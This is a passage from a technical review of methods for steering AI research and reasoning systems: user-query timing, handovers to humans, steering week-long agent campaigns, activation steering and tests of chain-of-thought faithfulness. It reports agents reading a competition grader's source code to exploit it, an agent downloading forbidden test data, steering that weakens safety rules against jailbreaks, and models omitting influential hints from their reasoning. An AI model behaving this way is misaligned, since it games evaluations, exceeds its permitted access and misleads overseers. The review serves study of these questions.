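The first column averages the published results for the four question sets that the interrupted versions came from. Interruptions lowered the newer model's scores much less, even without the extra training, and may affect current commercial models less still. The failure is easy to overlook because the cited sources will look right, but it is also easy to check for. A scientist who redirects a search should compare the last paragraph of the answer with the latest question, and restate the whole question if they don't match.

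### Deciding when to ask the user

Interruptions also run the other way, when the system stops to consult the user. SteER, a system for long research reports that appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, makes this choice with a formula. Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*, have it build a tree of research directions. At each branching point it compares the cost of a pause with the expected gain. The cost is

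$$C = C_0\left(1 + \frac{\text{pauses so far}}{\text{Tol}}\right)$$

where $C_0$ reflects how much the user dislikes interruptions and Tol is roughly how many questions the user will tolerate within one main direction. The gain comes from the branches that the user would probably drop:

$$\text{gain} = \sum_{\text{dropped branches}} (\text{cost of pursuing the branch} - \text{its usefulness})$$

SteER estimates a branch's usefulness from how well it fits the user's interests, how neglected its theme is and how much new information it should bring. It predicts that the user will drop a branch if even an optimistic estimate of its usefulness is lower than a pessimistic estimate for the best branch.

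Suppose $C_0$ is 0.7 and the user will tolerate one question per direction. SteER predicts that the user would drop two branches, which have costs of 0.8 and 0.7 and usefulness of 0.2 and 0.3. The expected gain from asking is $(0.8 - 0.2) + (0.7 - 0.3) = 1.0$. The first pause has a cost of 0.7, which is less than the gain, so SteER asks the user. A second pause in the same direction would have a cost of $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$, so with the same expected gain SteER would continue without asking.

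The formula does not account for anything the user might contribute. SteER lets people suggest new directions when it pauses, but the decision to pause depends only on the work they would save it. This leaves out the best reason to ask a clinician or a scientist, which is that they may know something the system does not. The formula also has no term for the harm a wrong branch could do, although Ai and colleagues say users could add one for risk.

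In the main test, a language model played the user on 200 questions. SteER scored 85.7 out of 100 for covering what the user wanted, compared with 79.5 for the best competitor, GPT-Researcher, and 75.7 for OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research. Both competitors received a full description of the user at the start, while SteER received only the first sentence of that description. OpenAI's system scored higher on insight, with 85.0 to SteER's 83.0.

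Unlike a real user, the simulated user worked from the same list of wanted topics that the judge used for scoring, so each pause gave SteER part of the marking scheme. Twelve graduate students also compared finished reports, and in 58 judgments they preferred SteER's coverage of the user's interests 86% to 90% of the time. They saw only the reports, so no person in the study experienced an interruption. None of these scores measures whether the reports were true.

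Ai and colleagues also tried letting a language model decide when to pause, and it far exceeded the budget of three questions. *Position* (2026) gave a research agent a tool for asking the user questions and tried it on ten complete research tasks. It concludes that agents could still get better at judging when to ask and how to ask for specific help. Even a crude fixed rule lets the user predict how often the system will interrupt.

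### Handing a case to a person

Sometimes the right intervention is to take the case away from the model. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses the length of the reasoning to decide when to do this. Models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them, so an unusually long chain of thought suggests a higher risk of error. The software needs only the number of tokens, which it can count even when the provider hides the text.

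Long reasoning can signal a mistake without causing it. Zellinger and Thomson compare this to a hospital that gives its strongest medicine to its sickest patients, where a careless analyst would conclude that the medicine kills people. Cutting the reasoning short would remove the signal and probably leave more errors.

Three reasoning models were tested on 500 of the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark. The last column gives the error rate among the answers the system kept.

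| Model | Error rate | Time per question | Cost per question | Error rate after handing over the longest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8% | 126 seconds | $0.0095 | About 1% at 7.5% handed over |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8% | 90 seconds | $0.079 | About 4% at 7.5%, about 3% at 20% |
| o3 | 3.8% | 68 seconds | $0.019 | No improvement |

The signal failed for o3. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's training had changed how length relates to difficulty, but could not check this. Anyone using this method has to test it on the exact model they run, and retest it after an update or a change in the effort setting.

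DeepSeek-R1's results show how to choose a threshold. Imagine 1,000 questions, of which the model would get 58 wrong.

| Share handed over | Cases for the person | Wrong answers still in the model's share | Wrong answers among the added cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 58 | |
| 7.5% | 75 | 37 | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| 20% | 200 | 24 | 13 of 125 (10%) |

The first 75 cases are a good use of the person's time, since more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. The next 125 contain far fewer errors. Whether they are worth the effort depends on the person's own error rate $h$ on such cases, the cost $k$ of handing one over, and the cost $L$ of a wrong answer that nobody catches. If $p$ is the chance that the model is wrong, handing over pays when

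$$p > h + \frac{k}{L}$$

Suppose the person gets 10% of these cases wrong and an uncaught error is as bad as 20 handovers. The threshold is $0.10 + 0.05 = 15\%$, so the hospital should hand over the first 75 cases and leave the other 125 to the model. If the person gets only 2% wrong, the threshold falls to 7% and the hospital should hand over all 200. However harmful errors are, the threshold never falls below the person's error rate $h$, because there is no point in passing a case to someone who is as likely as the model to get it wrong.

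Zellinger and Thomson assumed a perfect expert who answers instantly. They acknowledge that problems that are hard for the model may also be hard for the person, so the hospital should measure $h$ on the cases it would hand over. The study also covered only mathematics. In medicine, a long chain of thought might reflect a long patient record more than a difficult diagnosis.

The "fail fast" part of the title refers to a cheaper arrangement. Llama 3.1 405B, a fast non-reasoning model, first answers every question and estimates the chance that its answer is right. Depending on the estimate, the software keeps that answer, passes the question to the reasoning model, or sends it straight to the person. When Llama handled half of the questions this way, the system with DeepSeek-R1 took 26% less time and cost 36% less, but its average accuracy fell from 96% to 93%.

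Saving roughly three cents a question raised the error rate from about 4% to 7%. That may be reasonable for sorting a million database records, but it would be hard to defend in a clinic. The time saved was also smaller than a simple calculation predicts, because the quick model answers the easy questions and leaves the reasoning model with the ones that take longer.

### Steering research that runs for weeks

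Research agents work for so long that scientists usually change the goal or the plan instead of single steps. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng) keeps the plan as a live document, and a user can pause the agent, edit the plan, and then let the agent resume. This works even when the provider hides the chain of thought, because the plan is a separate file.

Queen and colleagues tested how well their system predicted the effects of mutations on proteins, with and without a machine learning scientist steering the hypotheses between rounds. Its predictions had a median correlation with laboratory measurements of 0.551 when the scientist steered and 0.531 when it worked alone. The steered version did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements.

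The difference is statistically significant across the sets of measurements. But the comparison covers only one steered project and one autonomous one, and two autonomous projects might also have differed by 0.02. The scientist's main contribution was to point the agent towards modelling mutation effects directly, whereas the autonomous version combined the scores of existing models.

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) records what a researcher told a group of agents over 34 days. The agents were working on an entry for a competition to predict how unfamiliar human cells respond when scientists turn down individual genes. The official grader accepted only two entries a day. The team's score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342, which put it 123rd of 1,458 teams. The campaign cost an estimated $7,703.

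The researcher sent 178 steering messages with a median length of ten words. The table paraphrases five of the messages that Wang and colleagues considered most important.

| Day | Message | What followed | Change in official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One of the six metrics is always zero, so reduce that error | The agents began to track the error behind the metric | +0.0448 |
| 12 | No gain in two days, so research more widely | The system read the grader's source code and found a weakness in its predictions | +0.0191 |
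| 22 | Look for genuinely new ideas | Most new methods failed and one helped | +0.0048 |
| 26 | The agents may add new datasets | They added six | +0.0082 |
| 28 | Try a particular published method | It passed all the local tests and then did worse officially | −0.0054 |

About a third of the total gain followed the first message. The metric gave zero for any error above a fixed limit, so every attempt looked equally bad and the agents had no reason to work on it. The team had little experience in cell biology, but noticing this took no special knowledge of the field. Still, this was a single campaign, and nobody can say how soon the agents would have found the problem themselves.

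Rules that the system could check, such as never submitting without a request, needed stating only once, but the researcher had to repeat guidance about effort. The researcher asked the system 14 times to put idle processors to work, including four times after it had built a tool to do this. The number of messages needed for each 0.01 of improvement rose from about 11.5 early on to 19.1 at the end, partly because the later gains were smaller.

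The agents did not need constant supervision. Stretches of more than six hours without a message made up 74% of the running time, and the agents reached one of their best results after about 21 hours alone. An earlier requirement that the researcher approve each official entry did harm. The agents held back entries until one looked clearly better, and the team got only one official result during a week without progress. A laboratory that requires approval at every step could deprive its agents of feedback in the same way.

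*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes even lighter steering. When progress stalled, people told the agent to favour structural changes over small adjustments to settings, and they later made it read its full research log at the start of each session. They did not prescribe a new research direction.

Some corrections require returning to an earlier state. In an earlier round of the protein project, Queen and colleagues found that their autonomous system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. An agent that they use to examine the records traced the problem to the round in which it began. They restored the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked the download and resumed from round 6. If they had kept only the latest version, they would have had to discard the project or guess which results the test data had affected. *MatHarness*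 (2026) describes a materials science system that also continues from the corrected state instead of starting over, and that logs each human intervention by its role.

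## Changing the model's internal activations

Someone who runs an open-weight model can redirect its reasoning without writing any text, by altering its activations. Tan and colleagues did this to raise compliance. The usual method is to add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model generates text.

### Building a steering vector

As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, each token in a transformer has a running list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. A steering vector is added to the same list, so later layers read it along with everything else.

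To build a vector for a behaviour such as checking a result, researchers collect passages in which the model does this and passages in which it doesn't. They record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract. As the model runs, they add a multiple of the difference to its current activations $h$:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}} \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

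Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Two passages with checking give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 2). Two passages without checking give (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average to (2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (3, 1). If the model's current activations are (2, 2), the result depends on the strength $\alpha$ as follows.

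| $\alpha$ | New activations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | Less checking |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) | Somewhat more checking |
| 1 | (5, 3) | First number at the average for checking |
| 10 | (32, 12) | Far outside any of the examples |

At the highest strength, the later layers receive values unlike any in training, and real models tend to produce repetitive text. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a high $\alpha$ and lower it until the repetition stops.

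The example also has a flaw. Suppose the second number tracks how hard the problem is. The passages with checking came from harder problems, so adding the vector increases the signal for problem difficulty as well as the signal for checking.

Steering can do harm at strengths well below those that make the text break down. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested a small reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems, varying the strength of a vector for reflection, which covers moments when a model reconsiders or switches approach.

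| $\alpha$ | −100 | −50 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.6% | 34.8% | 25.8% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 7.0% | 3.8% |

The model had only 1,024 tokens for each problem, so extra reflection probably used up the tokens it needed for an answer. The strengths look large because the researchers first scaled the vector to length one, so the strengths cannot be compared with those in other studies.

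### Separating strategies with a sparse autoencoder

Passages in which a model backtracks often include checks and new plans too, and a vector built from averages mixes them all. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that can help to separate them. It learns to rewrite the model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is a fixed direction called a feature, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and the sum while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero. Fang, Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features for 4,096 activations and allowed only 50 features at a time. The dictionary is large because a network stores concepts in overlapping directions and so represents more concepts than it has neurons. Because so few features are allowed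 at once, each one tends to stand for a single concept and is easier to name. Researchers can then use one feature as the steering vector.

To find a feature for each strategy, Fang, Wang and colleagues first kept those that raised the probability of words typical of a strategy, which left 143 features in one model and 357 in another. They then tested these on a small set of problems and chose the best one for each strategy.

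The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on competition mathematics. An attempt counted as a success if at least two of three judge models rated the next 512 tokens as showing the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text did.

| Strategy | Boosting typical words | Instruction inserted mid-reasoning | Single steering vector | Autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating and clarifying the problem | 44% | 62% | 74% | 92% |
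| Planning the next steps | 61% | 81% | 85% | 92% |
| Backtracking from a mistake | 39% | 12% | 55% | 78% |
| Verifying by another method | 49% | 23% | 51% | 70% |
| Trying out a hypothesis | 56% | 61% | 52% | 65% |

Inserting written instructions worked nearly as well as using features for hypotheses and fairly well for planning, but it seldom got the model to backtrack. Across both models, features succeeded in 76% of attempts on the mathematics problems and 87% on the graduate-level science questions, compared with 43% and 51% for written instructions.

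Features also changed more than vocabulary. When the researchers boosted words such as "another", a model wrote "another value" and kept testing numbers. With the verification feature, it began to look for a different approach to the problem. The judges did not assess whether this change was useful.

A separate experiment tested whether steering could help models correct wrong answers. The researchers added "wait" to the end of the reasoning behind each wrong answer so that the model would continue, then steered the continuation. A small program chose the strategy. Each cell gives the share of wrong answers corrected, first for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and then for Qwen3-8B.

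| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reflect and answer again | 14%, 10% | 1%, 4% | 3%, 7% |
| Adding "wait" only | 21%, 18% | 1%, 7% | 6%, 5% |
| "Wait" and a steering vector | 22%, 21% | 2%, 8% | 9%, 8% |
| "Wait" and an autoencoder feature | 33%, 24% | 6%, 14% | 12%, 12% |

Fang, Wang and colleagues describe the average gain over "wait" alone as a 7-point improvement in accuracy, but the gain is in the percentage of wrong answers corrected. If a model got 80 of 100 questions right, correcting another 7% of its 20 errors would add one or two right answers. The experiment also began only with answers known to be wrong. A doctor wouldn't know which answers were wrong, and would need to know how many right answers the same intervention would make wrong.

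### Choosing the passages behind the vector

The quality of a steering vector is limited by the passages used to compute it. An earlier method called SEAL finds reflection by searching the chain of thought for words such as "wait" and "verify". Zhuang and colleagues tested 541 passages found this way by having the model continue ten times from the point just before each one. For 54% of the passages, reflection appeared in none of the ten continuations, and for only 36 (6.7%) did it appear in at least eight.

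Unreliable passages weaken the vector. If $\delta$ is the true direction of the behaviour and $\bar{p}$ the average chance that it recurs, then under simplifying assumptions the averaged difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[v] \approx \bar{p}\,\delta$$

For all 541 passages, $\bar{p}$ was 0.167, so the vector contained about a sixth of the possible signal but no less noise. For the 36 reliable passages, $\bar{p}$ was about 0.9, or 5.4 times as much. Using only these 36 passages raised accuracy in the 1,024-token test from 42.6% to 49.6%. Random sets of 36 passages averaged 42.5%, so the improvement came from choosing better passages.

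In the main test, the model had 4,096 tokens, and the researchers subtracted the vector to reduce reflection. They had also removed the parts of the vector related to the question's subject, but this step contributed less.

| Method | Accuracy | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8% | 1,547 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | 67.2% | 1,116 |
| SEAL vector | 73.4% | 1,103 |
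| Vector from reliable passages | 78.4% | 1,008 |

A few words in the prompt produced more than a third of the largest gain, and Zhuang and colleagues tried only a limited set of wordings. Some of the improvement probably came from the model finishing within the token limit. That can't explain all of it, because the prompt shortened the reasoning about as much as SEAL did, but accuracy was six points lower than with SEAL.

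Where researchers apply the vector also matters. Zhuang and colleagues added theirs at paragraph breaks, at layer 20 of 28. Fang, Wang and colleagues got strong control over Qwen3-8B from features beyond layer 20 and little from those in the earliest layers.

### Directions taken from scientists' decisions

Mathematics problems have known answers, which makes it easy to test whether steering helped. *Metacognitive Steering* applies the method to open-ended research. Its developer, Autopoiesis Sciences, recorded scientists as they worked with its AI research assistant, including moments when they questioned an assumption or changed direction. For each of these interventions, software generated a counterpart with the same scientific content but a different stance, such as accepting a result instead of scrutinising it. The company ran both versions through Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model with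 a trillion parameters, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. It then removed the component that all the differences shared, which it attributed to the presence of an instruction.

A clustering program sorted the model's activations into three states. Scientists then read the reasoning associated with each state, observed the effects of steering, and named the states exploring broadly, working methodically, and challenging the current line of reasoning. When the model starts a response, a controller reads layer 36 of 61 to identify the model's state. The controller then blends the steering vectors that suit that state and adds the blend to the activations at four layers.

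The company judged the effect mainly by comparing a steered and an unsteered run on each of two tasks. The first task was a research problem about how models compute their answers. The unsteered model sampled several ideas and soon settled on one, while the steered model kept returning to rival ideas, studied one in depth and rejected it for a stated reason. The second task was to design a rocket that lands on solid-fuel motors, which cannot be throttled. The unsteered model chose a recovery method early, while the steered model left more of the design undecided.

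These are the changes the company wanted, but two pairs of runs are too few to separate the effect of steering from ordinary variation. Neither comparison included a model that was told, rather than steered, to keep its options open. *Metacognitive Steering* also acknowledges that the first comparison does not prove every steered conclusion correct.

The company built the steered model into a larger system, Columbus-1, which found eight security flaws in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software used by Linux. An outside laboratory reproduced all eight. The flaws are weak evidence that the steering vectors helped, because Columbus-1 also had tools, a long-term memory and a second model that sent written advice to the first, and the company reports no run without steering. The rocket had passed tests only in simulation.

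Successfully steering a trillion-parameter model would matter because smaller models may be easier to steer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that models can correct themselves and return to the task while they are still being steered, and that this was clearest in the largest model tested.

### Attempts to repair diagnostic errors

A doctor would want steering to fix a particular kind of mistake. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) examines 63 medical licensing questions that OpenAI's o1 had answered wrongly. Twenty-six of the questions were themselves flawed, with a missing figure or ambiguous wording. Two reviewers sorted the other 37 by the type of error in the written reasoning.

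| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing information | 11 | Stressed asbestos exposure and neglected weight loss, anaemia and heavy smoking |
| Treatment | 11 | Put an additional drug ahead of intravenous fluids |
| Diagnosis | 9 | Chose heparin after a brief stroke-like attack, before imaging the vessels |
| Ethics and statistics | 6 | Confused two kinds of bias in a study |

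Outsiders can't alter o1's activations, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They picked the features that were most active around words typical of reasoning, then boosted those features at two strengths.

| Test | Accuracy: none, strength 2, strength 4 | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8%, 59.7%, 58.9% | 1,682; 1,886; 2,912 |
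| MedMCQA | 50.5%, 52.2%, 52.5% | 1,287; 1,500; 2,457 |
| PubMedQA | 70.8%, 73.9%, 73.7% | 670; 861; 2,187 |

The gain on MedMCQA was not statistically significant. Doubling the strength made the reasoning much longer without making it clearly more accurate.

The reviewers gave the leading features names such as "protocol alignment", and several names resembled the error types. This resemblance doesn't show that the features repair those errors, because the errors came from o1, the features came from another model, and nobody tested whether boosting the protocol feature fixed protocol mistakes. Liu, Liu and Wright acknowledge this and say that future work should compare the results with those from boosting random features.

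They also argue that longer reasoning did not cause the gains, because longer answers were no more accurate than shorter ones within each condition. But models tend to write more on harder questions, which could hide a benefit from length. A fairer test would lengthen the reasoning by some other means and compare the scores.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct missed emergencies. Their 400 patient messages and case descriptions included 144 hazards, of which Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65, or 45%. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe ranked a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model had nearly perfect knowledge but failed to use it.

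The gap is probably smaller than that. The 45% came from a keyword search, and a better search raised it to 72.9%. The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source would already score about 83%.

The attempts at repair mostly failed. Each row shows how many hazards the model caught only after steering and how many it had caught before steering but then missed.

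| Intervention | Newly caught | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| 20 autoencoder features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Named medical concepts, in a second model | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, in the second model | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

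In the second model, Steerling-8B, changing concepts related to the hazard worked no better than changing random ones, even though the model routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which should make it easy to steer. The autoencoder's failure is weaker evidence against the method in general, because this autoencoder was a poor example. It was trained on only 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its features were active at once, compared with 50 in the work on reasoning strategies.

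Only the strong steering vector clearly succeeded, but these counts cover just hazards. A model that called every case an emergency would catch all 79 and lose none, so a hospital would also need to know the number of false alarms.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. Liu then tried 29 versions of steering, along with several alternatives, on 1,273 medical questions.

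| Method | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Vectors matched to the type of error | −0.2 |
| Vector shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Small network trained to adjust the activations | +2.8 |
| Best of ten prompts | +0.6 |
| Prompt asking the model to criticise its own answer | −5.9 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | +7.4 |

None of the 29 versions of steering gave a reliable gain, although steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers in the conditions where Liu counted the changes. The direction linked to these errors overlapped heavily with activity that the model needs to answer correctly. Removing it lowered the score by 3.6 points, while removing random directions barely changed it. A majority vote needs ten times the computation but no access to the activations, so a hospital using a commercial model could also use this method.

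The probe was more useful for flagging unreliable answers. When Liu used it to withhold the 40% of answers that looked least reliable, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points. Basu and colleagues likewise suggest using their probe to decide which cases to send to a person.

### Side effects and misleading labels

Steering one behaviour can disturb others. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that attempts to talk steered models into breaking their safety rules succeeded more often. Scores on general knowledge tests mostly moved by less than five points, though one moved by 12.3. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that many lost much of their effect when the task changed to summaries or emails. Combining vectors also made the text less coherent, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model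 to be both more cautious and more thorough.

Steering can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering raised accuracy on some logic tests to between 94% and 100% by changing which label the model favoured, "entailment" or "contradiction".

Feature names need similar caution. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) notes that autoencoders can merge a narrow concept into a broader one, and that they learn different features when retrained on the same data. A hospital that retrains its autoencoder therefore can't assume that the feature it had named "protocol alignment" still exists.

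It remains unsettled whether steering works better than prompting. Features and vectors did better than instructions at producing backtracking and reducing reflection. But Liu also cites a benchmark in which prompting beat every activation-based method on Google's Gemma-2 models, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. None of these studies tested whether clinicians or scientists made better decisions with a steered model. A laboratory trying steering should therefore compare it with a plain prompt, a random vector and a majority vote on its own cases, and count both the wrong answers each method corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong.

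It should also log the steering vector, layer and strength with every answer. Without this record, someone reading the chain of thought would see the model stop and look for a mistake, but couldn't tell that steering had caused this.

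## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A log can show that someone steered a model, but not whether the model's written reasons led to its answer. Faithful and unfaithful reasons can look the same, so an auditor has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

### The dispute over written reasoning

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought does not explain an answer unless further tests support it. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every factor that had an important effect, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition fits poorly because a model could accurately report bad reasoning, as they partly concede.

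One of their examples is a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. If a model writes that the third side is 16 but then uses 13 in the sum and reports 30, the 13 cannot have come from the written calculation. If the prompt falsely states that the sides add up to 32 and the model answers 32 without mentioning this hint, the written reasoning omits what the answer depended on.

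Researchers have found both kinds of failure in real models. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 digit by digit, but its activations showed that it had also used a kind of lookup table for sums of about that size. Barez and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the design of transformers, which do many calculations in parallel, whereas text is sequential.

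Researchers used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought by how much each relied on the text as a true account of the model's reasoning. They worry most about this reliance in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Of the 35 medical papers, which received extra checks, 14 relied on the text in this way for their method or their safety argument.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that much of the evidence for unfaithful reasoning comes from a test that is too narrow. Researchers plant a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the text doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava think such reasoning may only be incomplete.

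They first reproduced the usual result. In three small open-weight models, the test labelled at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought unfaithful. They then measured whether those same texts influenced the answer. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the reasoning the model writes without the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning it writes with it. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the hint has two effects:

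$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)] \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

The indirect effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the model is given the original question together with the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. If the probability rises from 10% to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points. For the professor hint, the effect was clearly above zero in all three models on every set of questions, so the reasoning contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the professor.

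This addresses the objection that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, but the reasoning could still omit something that influenced the answer. If a model argued for B because a professor chose B, but didn't mention the professor, its chain of thought would have a large indirect effect and the reader would still not know about the professor's influence. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem.

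Another of the reply's arguments is weaker. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled 16 chains of thought per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor came close to 90% in one model. They take this as a sign that the model's reasoning involved the hint all along and simply left it out of most versions. But a model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its texts would give nearly the same figure:

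$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

They reply that random mentions should produce a similar rise for every kind of hint, but the curve stayed nearly flat when they hid the answer in formatting code or marked it with black squares. The curve would also be nearly flat if the model mentioned those hints very rarely. A doctor who reads one answer also sees only a single attempt rather than 16.

Researchers who can look inside a model still need to intervene on it to test what produced its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal concepts active in a model's reasoning with those behind its direct answer. Overlap between them did not reliably show which concepts drove the answer, so the researchers also had to remove the shared concepts and measure the effect.

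### Removing the evidence a model cites

Outsiders can run an ablation test on a commercial model because it requires editing only the case, not the model's hidden reasoning. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and copy out the words in the question that each step relied on. Software then replaced those words with "REDACTED", one step at a time, and asked the question again.

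| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers before any redaction | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Steps whose redaction changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Redactions that turned a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Redactions that turned a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Removing steps broke more answers than it repaired for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that it improved answers more often than it harmed them, which would suggest that the models had invented many of the reasons afterwards, but they compare percentages of very different totals. GPT-5 started with 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones. A typical round of redactions therefore broke about 4.6 answers ($0.05 \times 92$) and repaired about 2.5 ($0.31 \times 8$), which matches the reported drop in accuracy from 92% to 90%. The same calculation gives about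 nine broken and two repaired for Claude, and about eight and two for Gemini.

Some of the repairs may also have had nothing to do with redaction. A model that picks its words partly at random can get a question wrong once and right the next time. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that a Llama model solved 59% of the problems labelled as flips when the researchers simply ran them again.

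The finding that about 90% of steps made no difference is more reliable, but it doesn't mean that the models ignored 90% of the evidence. One question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The software redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" but not the next sentence, where the models could still read that the baby had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.

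Even thoroughly deleting a piece of evidence can fail to show that the model used it. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of three findings: fever, a productive cough and a shadow on the X-ray. If a patient has all three, deleting any one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so the test would suggest that none of the cited evidence mattered. Yet deleting any two would change the diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

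### The newborn's score

Bolla and colleagues turn the ablation test into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of concepts whose deletion changes the answer}}{\text{number of concepts cited}}$$

The question about the newborn with the cleft palate and heart defect was what further tests would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which is common in DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts.

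| Cited concept | Described in the case? | Answer after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Facial abnormalities | Yes | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Yes | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Yes | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Apparently not | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Apparently not, but close to the chosen answer | Changed |

Three of the five deletions changed the answer, so the score is $3/5 = 0.60$. But DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands appear to be the model's own inferences. If the case never mentioned them, there was nothing to delete, and the second run repeated the first. If the software instead removed the matching answer option, the model could no longer choose it. In either case, a changed answer would not show that the concept had led to the original one. Counting only the three facts in the case lowers the score to $1/3 \approx 0.33$.

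Bolla and colleagues also ran a paraphrase test on the same question, in which GPT-4o-mini reworded it three times without changing the clinical details. After one rewording, the answer changed to a chromosome disorder. If any harmless edit had a one-in-three chance of changing the answer, at least three of five deletions would change it about 21% of the time, even if none of the deleted concepts mattered. Three rewordings are too few for a firm estimate of that chance, but the 0.60 is clearly fragile.

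### How often answers change anyway

The same noise may affect the 23.3% average across all six models, a score of 0.233. Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times without changing it, but they did not use those repeats as a control for the deletions. Their published figures allow a rough comparison. If a model gives its usual answer to a question in a share $a$ of runs, and there are five options, the chance that two runs disagree lies between

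$$1 - a \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - a^2 - \frac{(1-a)^2}{4}$$

These limits also hold for averages over many questions. The third column of the table applies them to the published consistency figures.

| Model | Usual answer | Expected change on a plain repeat | Change after deleting a cited concept | Change after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 8–15% | 25% | 16% |
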